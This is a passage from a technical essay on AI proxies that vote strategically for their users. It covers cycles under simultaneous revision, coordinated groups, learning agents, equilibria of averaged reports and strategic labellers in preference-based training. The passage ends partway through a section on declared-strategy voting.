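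A runoff can still improve on honest plurality. If C's supporters preferred B to A, 24 of the 41 voters would rank A last, and B would beat A 24 to 17 after the update. But a compromise candidate who comes third in the honest tally cannot win, however many voters prefer her to each of the leaders.

Other proxies produce different results from the same tally. Truth-biased proxies all keep their honest ballots, and A wins with 17 votes. If the proxies follow the Second Chance rule, all 15 of B's supporters switch at once to C, their second choice, because A, their last choice, is winning. C then beats A by 24 to 17, and no proxy changes its vote again.

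With three candidates, the runner-up needs to be only two votes ahead of third place, or one vote ahead if the gap between the two leaders is even. Parity matters because moving a ballot from one leader to the other changes the gap by two, so only an even gap can close exactly. With trembling-hand proxies, Kloeckner's 37-voter election would therefore settle after one update. The ten voters who favour candidate a switch to b, as before, but they don't return to a just because their votes for b are unnecessary.

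In the remaining cases, either there is a tie for second place, or second place leads third by one vote and the gap between the top two is odd. Weigel and colleagues give an example with nine voters. Four rank A>B>C, three rank B>A>C but like A almost as much as B, and two rank C>B>A. The honest tally is 4–3–2.

In the first update, C's supporters move to B while B's supporters move to A, because C is close behind and they would rather have A than risk a three-way tie. The tally is now 7–2–0, and both of B's votes come from C's supporters. With C out of contention, B's supporters return to B, who wins by five votes to four. The outcome is again a runoff between A and B, but it takes two updates.

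Near-ties for second place become rare as the electorate grows. If the preferences of $N$ voters are independent draws from a fixed distribution, one update is enough with probability at least $1-O(N^{-1/2})$. Quadrupling the number of voters therefore halves the bound on the chance that one update is not enough. If two candidates are more popular than all the others, that chance shrinks exponentially. In 2022, Fabricio Vasselai proved a similar result for voters who estimate from current vote shares how likely they are to be decisive. He showed that simultaneous revision converges in large electorates, and it also converged in his simulations of small ones. Trembling-hand proxies would almost certainly converge in a national electorate, but a committee of nine could easily start with a near-tie.

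### Cycles after a near-tie

The simplest cycle has four voters. Two rank A>B>C, voter 3 ranks B>C>A and voter 4 ranks C>B>A, and a random draw settles ties. The honest tally is 2–1–1. Voter 3's proxy can create a tie between A and C by switching to C, which its user prefers to a win for A. Voter 4's proxy can likewise create a tie between A and B by switching to B. If both switch at once, the tally is still 2–1–1. Each then has a reason to switch back, and they exchange ballots forever, though an organiser who saw only the totals would think the voting had settled.

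In other elections the totals keep changing too. Weigel and colleagues give two examples with six voters each, both of which start from an honest three-way tie:

| Tally (A–B–C) | C as the compromise | Changing winner |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | 2–2–2 | 2–2–2 |
| After update 1 | 1–1–4 | 1–4–1 |
| After update 2 | 0–0–6 | 3–2–1 |
| After update 3 | 2–2–2 | 3–2–1 |
| After update 4 | 1–1–4 | 2–2–2 |

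In the first election, two voters rank A>C>B, two rank B>C>A, one ranks C>A>B and one ranks C>B>A. All of them like their second choice more than half as much as their first, and the first four like C nearly as much as their favourite. Each would therefore rather elect her second choice for certain than accept a three-way draw. All six proxies switch their votes to the second choice at once, so C gets four votes from people who prefer someone else, while C's own supporters vote for A and B. C's supporters then return to C, who now has all six votes. Next, the supporters of A and B go back to their favourites, which restores the tie. A computer search found no three-round cycle in which fewer than six voters change their ballots, but Weigel and colleagues have proved only that at least four must do so.

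In the second election, B leads after the first update and A after the next two, so the closing time decides who wins. The tally doesn't change between the second and third updates, but three proxies change their ballots. One of them, which had voted for B, subtracts its own ballot, gets 3–1–1 and switches to A. In the next round it subtracts its vote for A, gets 2–2–1 and switches back to B. Closing the vote as soon as two tallies matched would end this cycle without reaching an equilibrium.

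Larger electorates allow longer cycles, even with only three candidates. For every odd number $\ell\ge 3$, Weigel and colleagues construct an election with $3(\ell+4)$ voters in which the tally repeats every $\ell$ updates and the full set of ballots every $2\ell$. When $\ell$ is 5, nine of the 27 voters rank A>C>B, nine rank B>C>A and nine rank C>A>B. The honest tally is 9–9–9. It changes to 0–0–27, then to 8–8–11, after which C's total cycles through 23, 17, 19, 21 and 15.

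The supporters of A and B form pairs who either both back their favourites or both back C, and small differences in how much they like C determine which pairs change in each round. The cycle requires carefully chosen utilities. C leads throughout, and whether a long cycle can also change the winner is an open question.

### Approval voting

Kloeckner's main examples use approval voting, where voters can approve as many candidates as they like. His voters follow Jean-François Laslier's *Leader Rule*. A voter approves every candidate she prefers to the expected winner, and she also approves the expected winner if she prefers that candidate to the expected runner-up. Laslier proved that if there is a Condorcet winner and everybody uses this rule, an equilibrium exists and the Condorcet winner wins in every equilibrium.

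In the 41-voter election, simultaneous revision reaches that equilibrium quickly. Suppose each proxy starts by approving only its user's favourite, so A leads with 17 and B is second with 15. B's supporters then approve B and C, and C's supporters approve C and A, which gives A 26 approvals, C 24 and B 15. Now that C is the runner-up, C's supporters stop approving A. C wins with 24 approvals to A's 17 and B's 15, and nothing changes after that. Kloeckner proves that the Leader Rule always leads to the Condorcet winner when voters and candidates lie on a line and voters prefer nearby candidates.

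With four candidates who don't fit on a line, the same rule may never elect the Condorcet winner. In his example with 6,131 voters, candidate a is the Condorcet winner but comes second in every round, while b, d and c take turns in first place. When b leads and a is second, every voter approves exactly one of the two. A majority prefers a to b, so a overtakes b by 3,111 approvals to 3,020. But even more voters prefer d to b, so d wins with 4,027 approvals.

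Outcomes get worse when voters refuse to approve candidates they dislike. Another of Kloeckner's elections has 12 voters: three rank a>b>c, three rank b>a>c, one will approve only a, and five will approve only c. When a is ahead of b, voters in the first two groups approve only their first choice, and c wins with five approvals to a's four and b's three. In the next round, both groups approve a and b, and a wins with seven approvals to b's six and c's five. The cycle then repeats, so c wins every second round even though seven of the 12 voters rank it last.

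To see how common such failures are, Kloeckner generated 100,000 random elections with six candidates for each of several models of voters' preferences. Among elections with a Condorcet winner, the Leader Rule allowed a cycle or equilibrium that did not elect that candidate in at most 1.3% of cases. This rose to between 3% and 15% when voters refused to approve anyone below a personal threshold, and was highest when voters and candidates lay on a line. An optimising proxy might well apply such a threshold, because doing so can prevent the election of a Condorcet winner its user dislikes.

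### Groups that coordinate their changes

Simultaneous revisions cause problems partly because each proxy revises without information about the others' upcoming changes. Proxies from one provider could instead agree on a joint change. *Complexity of (Non-)Convergence in Iterative Voting* (Goldberg, Mavronicolas and Wąs, 2026) studies plurality elections in which any group of voters may change their votes together to elect a candidate they all prefer to the current winner. The process stops only at a strong equilibrium, where no group can gain in this way.

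In the 41-voter election, voters starting from honest ballots reach a strong equilibrium in one joint change, when all 15 of B's supporters switch to C. But Goldberg and colleagues show that voters can't always reach a strong equilibrium, even when one exists. In their example, voters 1 and 2 rank a>b>c, voter 3 ranks b>a>c, voter 4 ranks c>a>b and voter 5 ranks c>b>a. Ties go to the alphabetically last candidate. The Condorcet winner is a, and the ballots are a strong equilibrium exactly when the first four voters all vote for a.

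To get there, voter 3 has to leave b for a, which she will do only while c is winning. Voter 4 has to leave c for a, which she will do only while b is winning. Since c can't win without voter 4's vote, voter 3 has to settle on a first. Goldberg and colleagues then check every case and find that, with voter 3 settled on a, b can't take the lead in time to make voter 4 follow. The groups never run out of profitable changes, and they can go round like this:

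| Change | Votes for a, b, c | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | 2, 1, 2 | c |
| Voter 3 switches to a | 3, 0, 2 | a |
| Voters 3 and 5 switch to b | 2, 2, 1 | b |
| Voter 4 switches to a | 3, 2, 0 | a |
| Voters 4 and 5 switch to c | 2, 1, 2 | c |

If only one proxy could move at a time, the process would stop after voter 3's first switch, with the Condorcet winner elected. Coordinated proxies can therefore undo a good outcome that uncoordinated proxies would leave in place.

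An auditor can easily check whether a set of plurality ballots is a strong equilibrium. For each losing candidate, she finds all the voters who prefer that candidate to the current winner, switches their votes to that candidate, and recounts. If no losing candidate wins this way, no group can gain by changing its votes.

Predicting whether groups will reach a strong equilibrium is much harder. Goldberg and colleagues prove that deciding whether they can do so from honest ballots within a given number of changes is NP-complete. In the election they construct, certain voters will switch to the eventual winner only while a candidate they dislike even more is ahead. Each such candidate can lead three of these voters to switch, so a fast route exists only if a limited number of candidates can lead them all to switch. Choosing a limited number of sets of three that cover a whole collection is a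 well-known NP-complete problem.

They also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a cycle of a given length starts from given ballots, if votes have different weights and some voters never change. This version resembles a shareholder meeting, and it is hard even with three candidates. In the proof, the answer depends on whether the adjustable blocks of votes can be divided into two equal halves. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that typical meetings are unpredictable. Goldberg and colleagues leave open whether their problems become easier when the number of voters or candidates is fixed.

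Even two proxies can cycle if they move at once without an agreement. Suppose each ranks its user's favourite first and the current winner last, unless the favourite is winning. One user ranks a>b>c and the other b>a>c, ties go to the alphabetically first candidate, and the rule is Bucklin, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest levels of preference to reach a majority:

- The honest rankings elect a. The second proxy moves a to the bottom and submits b>c>a.
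- Now b wins. The first proxy moves b to the bottom and submits a>c>b.
- Now c wins, because it is the only candidate in the top two of both rankings. Both proxies move c to the bottom, which restores the honest rankings.

So c, the last choice of both users, wins every third round. Goldberg and colleagues show that with $m$ candidates, two such proxies can make all $m$ win in turn under a class of rules. When there are three candidates and only one of the two proxies moves at a time, no rule in a broader class allows a cycle longer than two changes.

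### Proxies that learn from repeated elections

A proxy that reacts only to the latest tally ignores how the others reacted last time. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) proposes software "voting avatars" that would spare people repeated voting, and suggests training them by reinforcement learning, in which software gradually favours the actions that have produced the best results.

Airiau, Grandi and Perotto (2017), in *Learning Agents for Iterative Voting*, simulated learning agents in repeated plurality elections. The agents voted simultaneously and saw only the previous round's winner. Grandi (2022), in *Interaction and Expressivity in Collective Decision-Making*, reports that nine of them choosing among seven candidates elected the Condorcet winner in about 85% of cases where one existed. This was better than standard iterative voting and many established voting rules, but it took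 about 300 rounds.

Liekah (2023), in *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting*, extended the model to several yes-or-no proposals. Each agent treats its possible ballots like slot machines with unknown payouts. Under one of the two learning rules, it picks the ballot $a$ with the highest value of

$$q_t(a)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}},$$

where $q_t(a)$ is the average reward it has received after casting $a$, $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $N_t(a)$ is the number of times it has cast $a$. The square root makes the agent try neglected ballots again.

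One of Liekah's examples has three voters and three proposals. Each voter wants a different pair of proposals to pass and considers passing all three the worst outcome. If they vote honestly, every proposal gets two votes, so all three pass. In the simulations, agents learned to reach outcomes that they ranked higher on average. But Liekah points out that the ballots of agents who learn independently aren't guaranteed to converge, because each agent's best ballot keeps changing as the others learn.

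Proxies could also learn before the election. Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026), in *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, trained neural networks to vote in committee elections that used approval voting, with up to 40 voters and 20 candidates. When the networks had no information about one another's preferences, they learned to approve only their top few candidates. In the resulting equilibria, no voter could gain more than 0.05 in utility by deviating, with each voter's utilities scaled to add up to one. Each network votes only once in the actual election, so the votes can't cycle over a series of polls. However, the networks typically approved fewer candidates than would have been best for the group.

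### Slower and randomised revision

If cycles come from everyone moving at once, one remedy is to have each proxy sometimes wait. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) describes a simple version in which a participant whose choice is already a best response keeps it, and anyone else picks at random among the improvements and their current choice. This process is certain to reach an equilibrium eventually in any *weakly acyclic* game, where from every starting point some sequence of improvements by single participants leads to an equilibrium. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) credits a similar result, for best responses with random delays, to Peyton Young. Several participants may still move at once, but there is always some chance that they will move one at a time in an order that leads to an equilibrium.

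Plurality with equal votes and a fixed tie-breaking order is weakly acyclic, because direct replies lead to an equilibrium from any starting ballots. Borda is not weakly acyclic, because from some starting ballots no series of improvements ends in an equilibrium. Trembling-hand proxies have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium either, because some elections have no trembling-hand equilibrium. Weigel and colleagues leave open whether cycles persist when only some voters revise.

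In the four-voter election, two proxies kept exchanging ballots, and random delays stop this. The ballots become stable once only one of the two proxies moves in a round. If each moves with probability one half, this takes two rounds on average.

The delay has to be long enough for the number of proxies involved. In the 37-voter election, the truth-biased proxies settle once exactly one of the ten has switched to b. This happens in the first round about 39% of the time if each switches with probability 1/10, but only about 1% of the time if each switches with probability 1/2.

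In other elections, a short delay makes no difference. Kloeckner shows that in the approval election where c won every second round, the alternation continues even if 15% of voters keep their old ballots each time. A gradual response may not help either. When he let the share of voters who approved both a and b vary smoothly with the closeness of the race, simulations produced a chaotic sequence of winners with no repeating pattern.

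Copies of one model may also fail to act independently. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studies agents competing for limited capacity and concludes that the load stays predictable when they choose randomly and independently, but that they move together when they reason similarly about a shared history. A designer should therefore have each proxy draw an actual random number to determine whether it waits, instead of asking the model to decide.

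Experiments with language models suggest that letting proxies talk to one another may not help much either. In *DPBench* (2026), five agents had to share resources without blocking one another. When they acted simultaneously, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 to 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A single round of messages just before they acted made no statistically detectable difference. When they acted one at a time, four of the six kinds of agent tested never deadlocked.

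An organiser can impose turns without relying on the proxies. It could choose one proxy at random, accept its revision and publish the new tally before choosing the next. Under plurality, proxies that start from honest ballots and make their best direct replies would then be certain to stop revising eventually.

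## When proxies report numbers that are averaged

Groups often have to choose a number instead of a candidate, such as the share of a budget for schools or the score of a film, and a common rule is to average the reports. Chen and colleagues' AI representatives, described earlier, submit reports to such an average without taking account of one another. Optimising proxies do take account of one another, and most exaggerate as far as the scale allows. The result is still much easier to predict than in a plurality election, because an equilibrium always exists and all equilibria have the same outcome.

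### How far a proxy exaggerates

Suppose $n$ users choose a number between 0 and 1. User $i$ has an ideal outcome $r_i$ and wants the result to be as close to it as possible, and her proxy reports $v_i$. For the average to equal $r_i$, the reports have to add up to $nr_i$, so her proxy should report whatever is missing from the sum of the others. If that number is off the scale, the nearest end of the scale is best:

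$$v_i=\min\Big(\max\Big(nr_i-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j,\;0\Big),\;1\Big).$$

LeGrand, Roden and Cytron, in *Nonmanipulable collective decision-making for games*, give an example with three users whose ideals are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70. Honest reports average 0.45. The user who wants 0.70 needs a total of 2.1, and the other two reports add up to only 0.65, so her proxy would have to report 1.45. It reports the maximum, 1, instead. If all three proxies respond to the honest reports simultaneously, they report 0, 0.25 and 1. The middle proxy then lowers its report to 0.2, and after that no proxy can gain by changing its report.

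The outcome is 0.40. The proxy for the user who wants 0.25 is already reporting 0, so it can't lower the average further, and the proxy for the user who wants 0.70 is already reporting 1, so it can't raise it. The remaining user gets exactly the 0.40 she wants, but her proxy has to report 0.20 to get it.

The same pattern holds in every equilibrium. If a user wants a higher number than the outcome, her proxy must be reporting 1, because otherwise it could raise the average, and if she wants a lower one, it must be reporting 0. A proxy can report a number in between only if the outcome is exactly what its user wants.

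To play this game, a proxy needs only the sum of the other reports, which it can work out from a published average and the number of participants. Often it needs to know only whether the average will end up above or below its user's ideal.

People seem to exaggerate less than the theory predicts. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, cite an experiment by Marchese and Montefiori in which people misreported only mildly and the outcome fell between the honest and the strategic one. They also point to a French training tax that works like a weighted average, since each firm decides how to divide its payment among teaching institutions. Most firms, especially small ones, give everything to one institution, as the theory predicts, though a small firm might do this just to save paperwork. An AI proxy would not share people's reluctance to exaggerate, and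 it would have no paperwork to save.

### Why there is only one outcome

LeGrand (2008), in *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting*, proves that the equilibrium outcome is unique. Let $y$ be the average in some equilibrium, so that the reports add up to $ny$. Every user whose ideal is above $y$ has a proxy that reports 1, so there are at most $ny$ such users. Only users whose ideal is at least $y$ can have proxies that report more than 0, and no report exceeds 1, so there are at least $ny$ of these users. Therefore

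$$\#\{i: r_i>y\}\;\le\; ny\;\le\;\#\{i: r_i\ge y\}.$$

Now suppose a higher number $y'$ also satisfied both inequalities. Everyone whose ideal is at least $y'$ has an ideal above $y$, so

$$ny'\le\#\{i:r_i\ge y'\}\le\#\{i:r_i>y\}\le ny,$$

which is impossible if $y'$ is larger than $y$.

The individual reports can still vary. If the ideals are 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.88, the outcome is always 0.7, but the proxies of the two users who want 0.7 can submit any two reports that add up to 1.5. LeGrand shows that an equilibrium always exists by constructing one. Every report starts at 0, and each proxy then revises once, beginning with the user who has the highest ideal.

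### The outcome as a median

The equilibrium outcome can also be found without simulating any revisions. It is the median of the $n$ ideals and the $n-1$ evenly spaced points between 0 and 1:

$$y=\mathrm{med}\Big(r_1,\dots,r_n,\;\tfrac1n,\tfrac2n,\dots,\tfrac{n-1}n\Big).$$

This follows from the two inequalities. The list contains $2n-1$ numbers, so $y$ is the median if at most $n-1$ of them lie above it and at most $n-1$ below. Let $y$ be strictly between 0 and 1, and write $\lfloor ny\rfloor$ for $ny$ rounded down to a whole number. At most $\lfloor ny\rfloor$ ideals and exactly $n-1-\lfloor ny\rfloor$ fixed points lie above $y$, so at most $n-1$ numbers do in total. The same argument, with $ny$ rounded up, shows that at most $n-1$ numbers lie below $y$.

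In the three-user example, the five numbers in order are 0.25, 1/3, 0.40, 2/3 and 0.70, so the median is 0.40. The outcome need not be any user's ideal. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003), which proves the median formula, gives an example with ideals of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The fixed points are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the median of all seven numbers is 0.5, which is no user's ideal. Two proxies report 0 and two report 1.

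Renault and Trannoy connect the formula to a theorem that Hervé Moulin published in 1980. Moulin considered single-peaked preferences and rules that use only people's ideal points, treat everyone alike and never choose an outcome that could be improved for one person without harming another. He showed that such a rule is immune to misreporting exactly when it takes the median of the $n$ reported ideals and $n-1$ fixed numbers. The ordinary median rule for an odd number of people places half of the fixed numbers at 0 and half at 1. Averaging rewards exaggeration, but when every proxy exaggerates strategically, the outcome is the one that Moulin's median rule with evenly spaced fixed numbers would choose from honest reports. LeGrand and colleagues use this fact to design a system that computes the equilibrium for its users.

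### The 41 voters choose a location

Suppose the 41 voters from the running example must choose where to put a clinic on their ten-kilometre road. A's supporters live at kilometre 0, C's at kilometre 4 and B's at kilometre 10, and each voter wants the clinic as close as possible. Honest reports average 4.54. In equilibrium, A's supporters report 0, B's report 10, and the reports of C's supporters add up to 14, an average of about 1.6. This puts the clinic at kilometre 4, beside the supporters of C, the Condorcet winner.

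Starting from honest reports, the proxies reach this outcome after six changes, all by C's supporters, if they take turns, but they never reach it if they revise simultaneously. The average is initially too high for C's nine supporters, so each of their proxies lowers its report to 0 as if it were the only one responding, and the average falls to 3.66. All nine then report 10, which raises the average to 5.85, and it keeps alternating between these two values. If each proxy corrected only a ninth of the error, they would reach kilometre 4 in one step, but they would have to know how many other proxies were about to respond.

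Every equilibrium is strong, meaning that no group of proxies can change their reports together and make all of their users better off. Proxies for users who want a higher outcome already report the top of the scale, and proxies for users who want a lower one report the bottom. Renault and Trannoy credit this result to Bilodeau.

### Comparison with honest reports

Whether strategic proxies improve the outcome depends on how one measures it. In the three-user example, the total distance between the outcome and the users' ideals falls from 0.50 under honest reporting to 0.45 in equilibrium, but the total squared distance rises from 0.105 to 0.1125. For the clinic, the total distance falls from 163.9 to 158 kilometres, while the total squared distance rises from about 800 to 812.

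Strategic reports can never reduce the total squared distance, because the average of honest reports already minimises it. Total unsquared distance is lowest at the median of the ideals, which is 0.40 for the three users and kilometre 4 for the clinic. In both cases, exaggeration happens to move the outcome from the average to the median.

Strategic reporting can also increase the total distance between the outcome and what users want. Suppose nine of ten users want 0 and the tenth wants 0.1. Honest reports average 0.01. If the tenth user's proxy reports 1, the average rises to exactly the 0.1 she wants, and the other nine proxies can't lower it because they already report 0, the bottom of the scale. Total distance rises from 0.18 to 0.9, and total squared distance from 0.009 to 0.09. Users near the end of the scale have little room to exaggerate in that direction, so the proxies of users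 closer to the middle can pull the average away from them.

The result is harder to judge when half the users want 1 and the other half want 0.5. Honest reports average 0.75. In equilibrium, the proxies of the users who want 0.5 report 0 and the others report 1, so the outcome is 0.5. This is exactly what the users who want 0.5 asked for, and it is 0.5 away from what the rest want. The average distance per user is 0.25 either way, but strategic reporting doubles the average squared distance from 0.0625 to 0.125.

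This is also as far as strategic reports can move the average in a large population. There, the outcome $y$ is essentially equal to the share of users whose ideals are above it. For a given $y$, the honest average $m$ is highest if those users all want 1 and everyone else wants $y$, which gives $m=2y-y^2$. It is lowest if they want barely more than $y$ and everyone else wants 0, which gives $m=y^2$. Rearranging gives the bounds that Renault and Trannoy prove:

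$$1-\sqrt{1-m}\;\le\;y\;\le\;\sqrt m.$$

If the honest average is 0.5, strategic proxies can move it only to between 0.29 and 0.71, whereas the median of the ideals could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Renault and Trannoy describe this shift of 0.21 as the largest possible. However, their formula gives a shift of up to 0.25 when the honest average is 0.25 or 0.75, as in the example with half the users at 1 and half at 0.5.

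### Changing the scale or the weights

An organiser can influence the strategic outcome by choosing which numbers proxies may report. If the scale runs from $s$ to $t$ and users' ideals lie between 0 and 1, the fixed points in the median formula become $s+(t-s)k/n$ for $k=1,\dots,n-1$. When $n$ is odd, a very wide scale centred on 0.5 puts half of these points below 0 and half above 1, so the outcome is the ordinary median of users' ideals.

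LeGrand illustrates this with five critics' ratings of the film *Videodrome*: 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88. Their honest average is 0.716. If the critics report strategically, the outcome is 0.7 when the scale runs from 0 to 1, and 0.8, the median, when it runs from −99 to 100. LeGrand then looked for the scale that brought the strategic outcome closest to the honest average across more than 4,000 films, treating the published ratings as honest. The best scale ran from roughly −1 to 2, with a typical error of about 0.03. The best scale for budgets could be quite different, because it depends on how people's ideals are distributed.

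Narrowing the scale can also be useful. In Spain and Italy, taxpayers may direct a small share of their income tax to the church, and the limit on that share caps their reports. Renault and Trannoy are interested in averaging because it gives minorities some influence. If 60% of people want all school funding spent on Hebrew schools and 40% want it all spent on Arabic schools, majority voting funds only Hebrew schools, while averaging splits the money 60–40. Honest reports are an equilibrium here because everyone already wants an extreme. When preferences are less extreme, a minority can pull the outcome too far by exaggerating, and a cap limits this effect.

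Renault and Trannoy's formula also covers unequal weights, such as shareholdings or tax payments. The fixed points are the running totals of the users' weights, added in order from the highest ideal to the lowest. A large shareholder therefore creates a wide gap between two neighbouring fixed points, and her ideal is the outcome if it falls in that gap.

### Several numbers at once

A group may have to choose several numbers together, such as the two coordinates of a building site. If each number can take any value in its own range regardless of the others, the possible outcomes form a box, and the one-dimensional analysis applies to each number separately.

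The welfare results get worse, however. Bailey and Tovey give an example in which three users want the points (0, 0), (0, 1/3) and (1/3, 0) in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. If the proxies report honestly, the outcome is (1/9, 1/9), and its total squared distance from the users' points is 4/27. In equilibrium, the proxies report (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), which moves the outcome to (1/3, 1/3) and triples the total squared distance to 4/9.

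All three users end up further from their ideal than under honest reporting. The user who wants (0, 1/3), for example, gets the right second coordinate, but her straight-line distance from the outcome grows from about 0.25 to 0.33. Every user would gain if all three proxies switched to honest reports together, so this equilibrium, unlike the one in one dimension, is not strong. Here, proxies from a single provider could help all of their users by agreeing not to exaggerate.

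Bailey and Tovey measure such losses by the *price of anarchy*, the worst-case ratio between the cost of an equilibrium outcome and the cost of the honest one, both calculated from the users' true ideals. They study three rules and judge each by the cost it is designed to minimise. The median rule takes the median of each coordinate and minimises total distance measured along the axes. The mean minimises total squared distance, and the Euclidean rule minimises total straight-line distance. With $n$ users, the results are:

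| Rule | Outcome space of any convex shape | Box-shaped outcome space |
|---|---|---|
| Median | No upper limit | 1 |
| Mean | No upper limit | Between $n$ and $2n$ |
| Euclidean | No upper limit | No upper limit |

A price of 1 means that manipulation never raises the cost. The results for the median and Euclidean rules assume that proxies are minimally dishonest. In the example with ten users, nine of whom want 0, manipulation raises the squared cost tenfold, which shows why the price for the mean is at least $n$.

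The shape of the outcome space matters because pushing in one direction can force a proxy to push in another as well. Bailey and Tovey use a wide, shallow triangle that opens upwards. Suppose its corners are (0, 0) and roughly (−149, 15) and (149, 15). One user wants (0, 0), and the other two want points about one unit up the left and right sides. Honest reports average about (0, 0.07). In equilibrium, the proxies of those two users report the far corners. Their sideways pushes cancel, but their upward pushes add up, so the outcome is (0, 10). The total squared distance rises from about 2 to about 298.

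The unlimited losses under the other two rules are less worrying, because honest reports are also an equilibrium in Bailey and Tovey's examples. Proxies that start with honest reports have no reason to change them, whereas under the mean, proxies can settle only on the bad outcome. The examples also require an even number of users, at least four, and a tie-breaking rule that picks a point between the tied extremes. In the example for the Euclidean rule, all users but one want (0, 0) and the last wants a point just above it, but half of the proxies report (−1, 1) and half report (1, 1). The outcome is (0, 1), and any proxy that switches to an honest report breaks the tie in favour of the opposite corner, which is even worse for its user.

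The possible budgets don't form a box, because the shares have to add up to one. LeGrand and colleagues ran 20 million simulated budget votes with three to six spending categories and 2 to 13 voters. The reports always reached an equilibrium, and rerunning the same vote with a different order of turns always produced the same average. They had no proof that these results always hold.

A proof follows from Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Battling Influencers Game*, if each user wants to minimise straight-line distance. They study participants who choose points $x_i$ in any bounded, closed convex space and want the weighted sum $\sum_i w_ix_i$ to land near their targets $t_i$. Leaving out a constant background influence, they show that a single function tracks every participant's incentives:

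$$\phi(x)=\Big\|\sum_i w_ix_i\Big\|^2-2\sum_i w_i\,t_i\cdot x_i.$$

When one participant changes her report, $\phi$ changes by exactly the same amount as her squared distance from the outcome. Best responses made one at a time therefore keep lowering $\phi$ and lead to an equilibrium. The equilibria are exactly the points where $\phi$ is lowest. If two of them had different outcomes, the reports halfway between them would make $\phi$ even lower, which is a contradiction. All equilibria therefore have the same outcome, though there may be infinitely many of them.

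### Strategic feedback in AI training

Wu and colleagues developed their model with AI training in mind. The participants could be organisations that supply training data, and the weighted sum represents the trained model's values. They prove that if no two suppliers have the same target, at most one submits a point in the interior of the allowed space, and the rest submit points on its boundary. If one supplier does submit an interior point, the trained model ends up exactly at that supplier's target.

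Even that supplier usually misrepresents its values. Suppose two suppliers each submit a point between 0 and 6, and the model ends up at the average. The first supplier's target is 1 and the second's is 2. In equilibrium they submit 0 and 4, and the model ends up at 2. A developer who assumed the submissions were the true targets would place the second supplier above the midpoint of 3, although its target is below the midpoint.

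Real training is more complicated than a weighted sum. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of model outputs, and the developer uses their choices to estimate a reward function that the model then learns to maximise. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) find that when labellers have different preferences, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under one existing method. In their example, the labeller strongly disagrees with the others and gains influence by claiming to care a great deal about a feature that matters to no one.

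Preventing such lies completely can greatly reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that with $k$ labellers, any method immune to misreporting achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, which is less than 3% for 41 labellers.

They can do much better if the achievable combinations of features form a box, the same condition that protects the median rule in Bailey and Tovey's analysis. Their method estimates each labeller's reward function, takes the median of each coefficient and allows cautiously for estimation error. Labellers can then gain only a little by lying, and the limit on that gain halves when each labeller makes four times as many comparisons. But features of AI outputs often conflict. An answer can't be both very short and very detailed, for example, so the achievable combinations may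 not form a box.

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, take a different approach that works when reports can later be checked against the truth. In one of their examples, drivers tell a navigation platform how likely it is that a road is congested, and the platform fine-tunes its language model on a weighted average of their reports. Road sensors later show who was right, and the platform adjusts each driver's weight based on accuracy. Drivers who want lasting influence do best by reporting honestly.

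Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the accumulated loss compared with always relying on the most accurate worker. Under their mechanism, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the median of the reports is used instead, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the most accurate worker never gains extra weight. But the mechanism can't be used for questions of taste or values, where no sensor will ever show who was right.

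Both papers look for methods that make honesty worthwhile, but don't work out where existing training methods would settle if every labeller had an optimising proxy. Wu and colleagues do solve for an equilibrium in which everyone is strategic, but only for weighted sums. Drawing on earlier work about labellers whose differences the model can't observe, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that training on comparisons is closer to a Borda count. It suggests replacing this averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that elect a Condorcet winner.

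## Whether users should tell their own proxy the truth

The results so far assume that each proxy knows its user's true preferences. But the user decides what to tell it, and she could lie. A simple argument suggests that she has no reason to:

1. The user wants the best outcome according to her true preferences.
2. Her proxy casts the ballot that gets the best outcome according to the preferences she states, given how everyone else is voting.
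3. If she tells it the truth, no other ballot could therefore get her a better outcome.
4. A lie could only make her proxy cast a different ballot, so it can't help her.

The first three steps are sound for any proxy that plays a best response, but the fourth doesn't account for the other proxies. Step 3 compares her possible ballots while everyone else's stay the same. If the other proxies respond to a tally, a different ballot from her proxy can lead them to change theirs too. She can therefore benefit from lying to her proxy because of how the others respond, even if her own proxy then votes for the wrong candidate.

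### Declared-strategy voting

In 1996 Lorrie Cranor and Ron Cytron proposed *declared-strategy voting*, in which voters state their preferences and a central computer votes strategically for each of them. Cranor's web page *Declared-Strategy Voting* gives the example of people who supported Ross Perot, who finished third in the 1992 US presidential election. They could vote for him and waste their vote, or vote for their second choice and hide their real opinion. Under declared-strategy voting, they would rate all the candidates, and the computer would vote for Perot only if he had a decent chance of winning.

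To choose a vote, the computer needs the voter's utility $u_i$ for each candidate $i$ and a *pivot probability* $p_{ij}$ for each pair, which is the probability that one vote will make or break a tie for first place between $i$ and $j$. In *Expected-Utility Model*, a section of her dissertation, Cranor adopts a formula from McKelvey and Ordeshook. Up to a constant factor, the expected gain from voting for $i$ instead of abstaining is

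$$G_i=\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}\,(u_i-u_j),$$

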